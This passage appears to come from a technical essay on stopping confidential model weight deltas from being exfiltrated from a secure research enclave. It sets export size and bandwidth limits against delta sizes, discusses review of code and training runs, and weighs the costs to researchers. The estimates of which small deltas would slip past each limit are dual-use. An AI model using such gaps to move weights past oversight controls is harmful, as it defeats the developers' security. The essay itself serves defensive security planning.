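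The sizes show which files a given limit excludes:

| Total exports allowed | Largest listed file that fits, Qwen2.5-7B | Largest listed file that fits, 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | Whole model, BF16 | Whole model, 4-bit |
| 200 GB | Whole model, BF16 | One-bit delta |
| 10 GB | Whole model, 4-bit | One pattern per matrix |
| 1 GB | One-bit delta | Adapter without the experts |
| 100 MB | Signs of 1% of the changes | Tiny RL update |
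| 10 MB | One pattern per matrix | Tiny RL update |
| 1 MB | Tiny RL update | Tiny RL update |

A 10 GB limit is useless for the smaller model, because the whole model fits at low precision even without using the base. For the trillion-parameter model, the same limit blocks every general-purpose delta in the table. No practical limit blocks an update of under a kilobyte, because almost any research result is larger.

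### Why room for a delta is not evidence of one

A file's size limits how much it can contain, so a 1 MB file can't hold a 0.95 GB delta. A 0.95 GB file could, but ordinary research produces many files of that size.

Activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model reads text. Qwen2.5-7B produces 3,584 of them per token after each layer, which take up 7,168 bytes at 16 bits each. Recording one layer while the model reads 133,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, creates a file as large as a one-bit delta. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more readable features, takes up 822 MB if it has 16 times as many features as the layer has activations.

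Even a very small exported result can be large enough to hold a tiny RL update. For example, researchers often look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as whether a statement is true. One direction takes 7 kB, several times the size of the RL updates that fit in under a kilobyte.

A company that suspected every file large enough to hold a delta would suspect nearly all its researchers. It can rule out a particular kind of delta when a file is too small to contain one. Otherwise, it has to find out what the file contains and how the researcher made it.

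### Setting a limit on exports

An export limit should apply to a whole project, because a limit on each file doesn't limit the total. It also shouldn't renew automatically each month. At 100 MB a month, a project could export 1.2 GB in a year, more than a one-bit delta of Qwen2.5-7B. If several projects study the same model, the company also needs a limit on their combined exports.

The limit should also be based on the size of a useful delta. A limit of 1% of a BF16 model's size would allow 0.16 bits per parameter, which can be enough for a useful delta. At 0.125 bits, three lightly trained 13-billion-parameter models kept between 60% and 92% of their gains. A tenth of that limit, or 0.016 bits per parameter, would be 15 MB for Qwen2.5-7B and 2 GB for a trillion-parameter model. Of the deltas in the table, only a single pattern per matrix, the small adapter for the larger model, and tiny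 RL updates would fit. A company that trained its model mainly with RL or as a small adapter would need a lower limit or stricter review.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study of how developers can prevent theft, recommends physical limits on the bandwidth between systems that hold weights and the outside world. It also recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access.

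Small deltas weaken a bandwidth limit just as they weaken a size limit. At one megabit per second, all of Qwen2.5-7B would take 34 hours to leave the enclave, which might give staff time to notice. A one-bit delta would take about two hours, and the signs of 1% of the changes would take less than 12 minutes. For a model with a trillion parameters, the three times would be 185 days, 12 days and 25 hours. A slow connection is still useful, especially for large models, but the company should calculate the export time from the size of the delta rather than the full model.

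### Controlling what the files contain

Many projects don't need to export tensors. A researcher who wants to know how often a model gives false answers needs only a score. The company can run an agreed test with its own code and release only the scores, rounded to three digits. A thousand such scores contain at most about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kB.

That is still more than some tiny RL updates, so small size isn't the only protection. The company's code also calculates the numbers from a test that both sides agreed on beforehand, so the researcher doesn't choose them. This protection disappears if researchers can supply any code they like and call its output a score.

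For other files, staff can review the code that produced them, checking which inputs it reads and whether its output is what the project said it would produce. They can then rerun the code and compare the results, with a tolerance for the small differences that are normal on GPUs.

Review matters most when size limits can't stop an export. Making a tiny copy of an existing fine-tune takes a training run inside the enclave. If researchers must get approval for every training run, staff can ask what the trained file is for before it exists. Staff won't catch everything this way, but a training run is much easier to notice than a kilobyte of exported data.

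Hospitals and statistical offices have a similar problem when they let researchers analyse personal records in closed systems called trusted research environments, because a model trained there may have memorised some of the records. In 2022, the British project GRAIMATTER published recommendations on releasing such models. It advised staff to consider the risk from the start of a project and to test a model with simulated attacks before releasing it. One alternative is to keep the model inside and let outsiders send it questions. A related project, SACRO, developed software that checks statistical results as researchers produce them and passes them to a human, who decides whether to release them.

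These rules protect the people in the training data, and the tests would not detect a weight delta. The procedure is still useful for a confidential fine-tune because software can clear simple results quickly, which leaves people more time to check the files that contain tensors.

### What the safeguards cost researchers

Scores, graphs and short tables fit easily within the 15 MB limit, which also has room for around 2,000 directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. Collections of activations are too large, since the limit allows only one layer's activations for about 2,100 tokens, or a few pages of text. The sparse autoencoder described above is more than 50 times too large.

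This makes it harder for others to check published work. They can read that a feature responds to deception, for example, but can't download the activations and look for a better explanation. The company can partly make up for this by storing the large files in the enclave and letting a second team in to repeat the analysis. That takes more work than a download, and it gives the company a say in who may check the results.

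Reviewing code takes time on both sides. Exploratory research often involves dozens of small experiments, and waiting several days after each one would slow it badly. The delay matters less if researchers can see all their results inside the enclave and need approval only for what they export.

A limit in bits per parameter is much less restrictive for large models. At 0.016 bits per parameter, a project on a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2.5 could export 2 GB. Kimi K2.5 has more than 130 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B, but only twice as many activations per token after each layer (7,168). The researcher could therefore export one layer's activations for about 140,000 tokens, compared with 2,100 for the smaller model.
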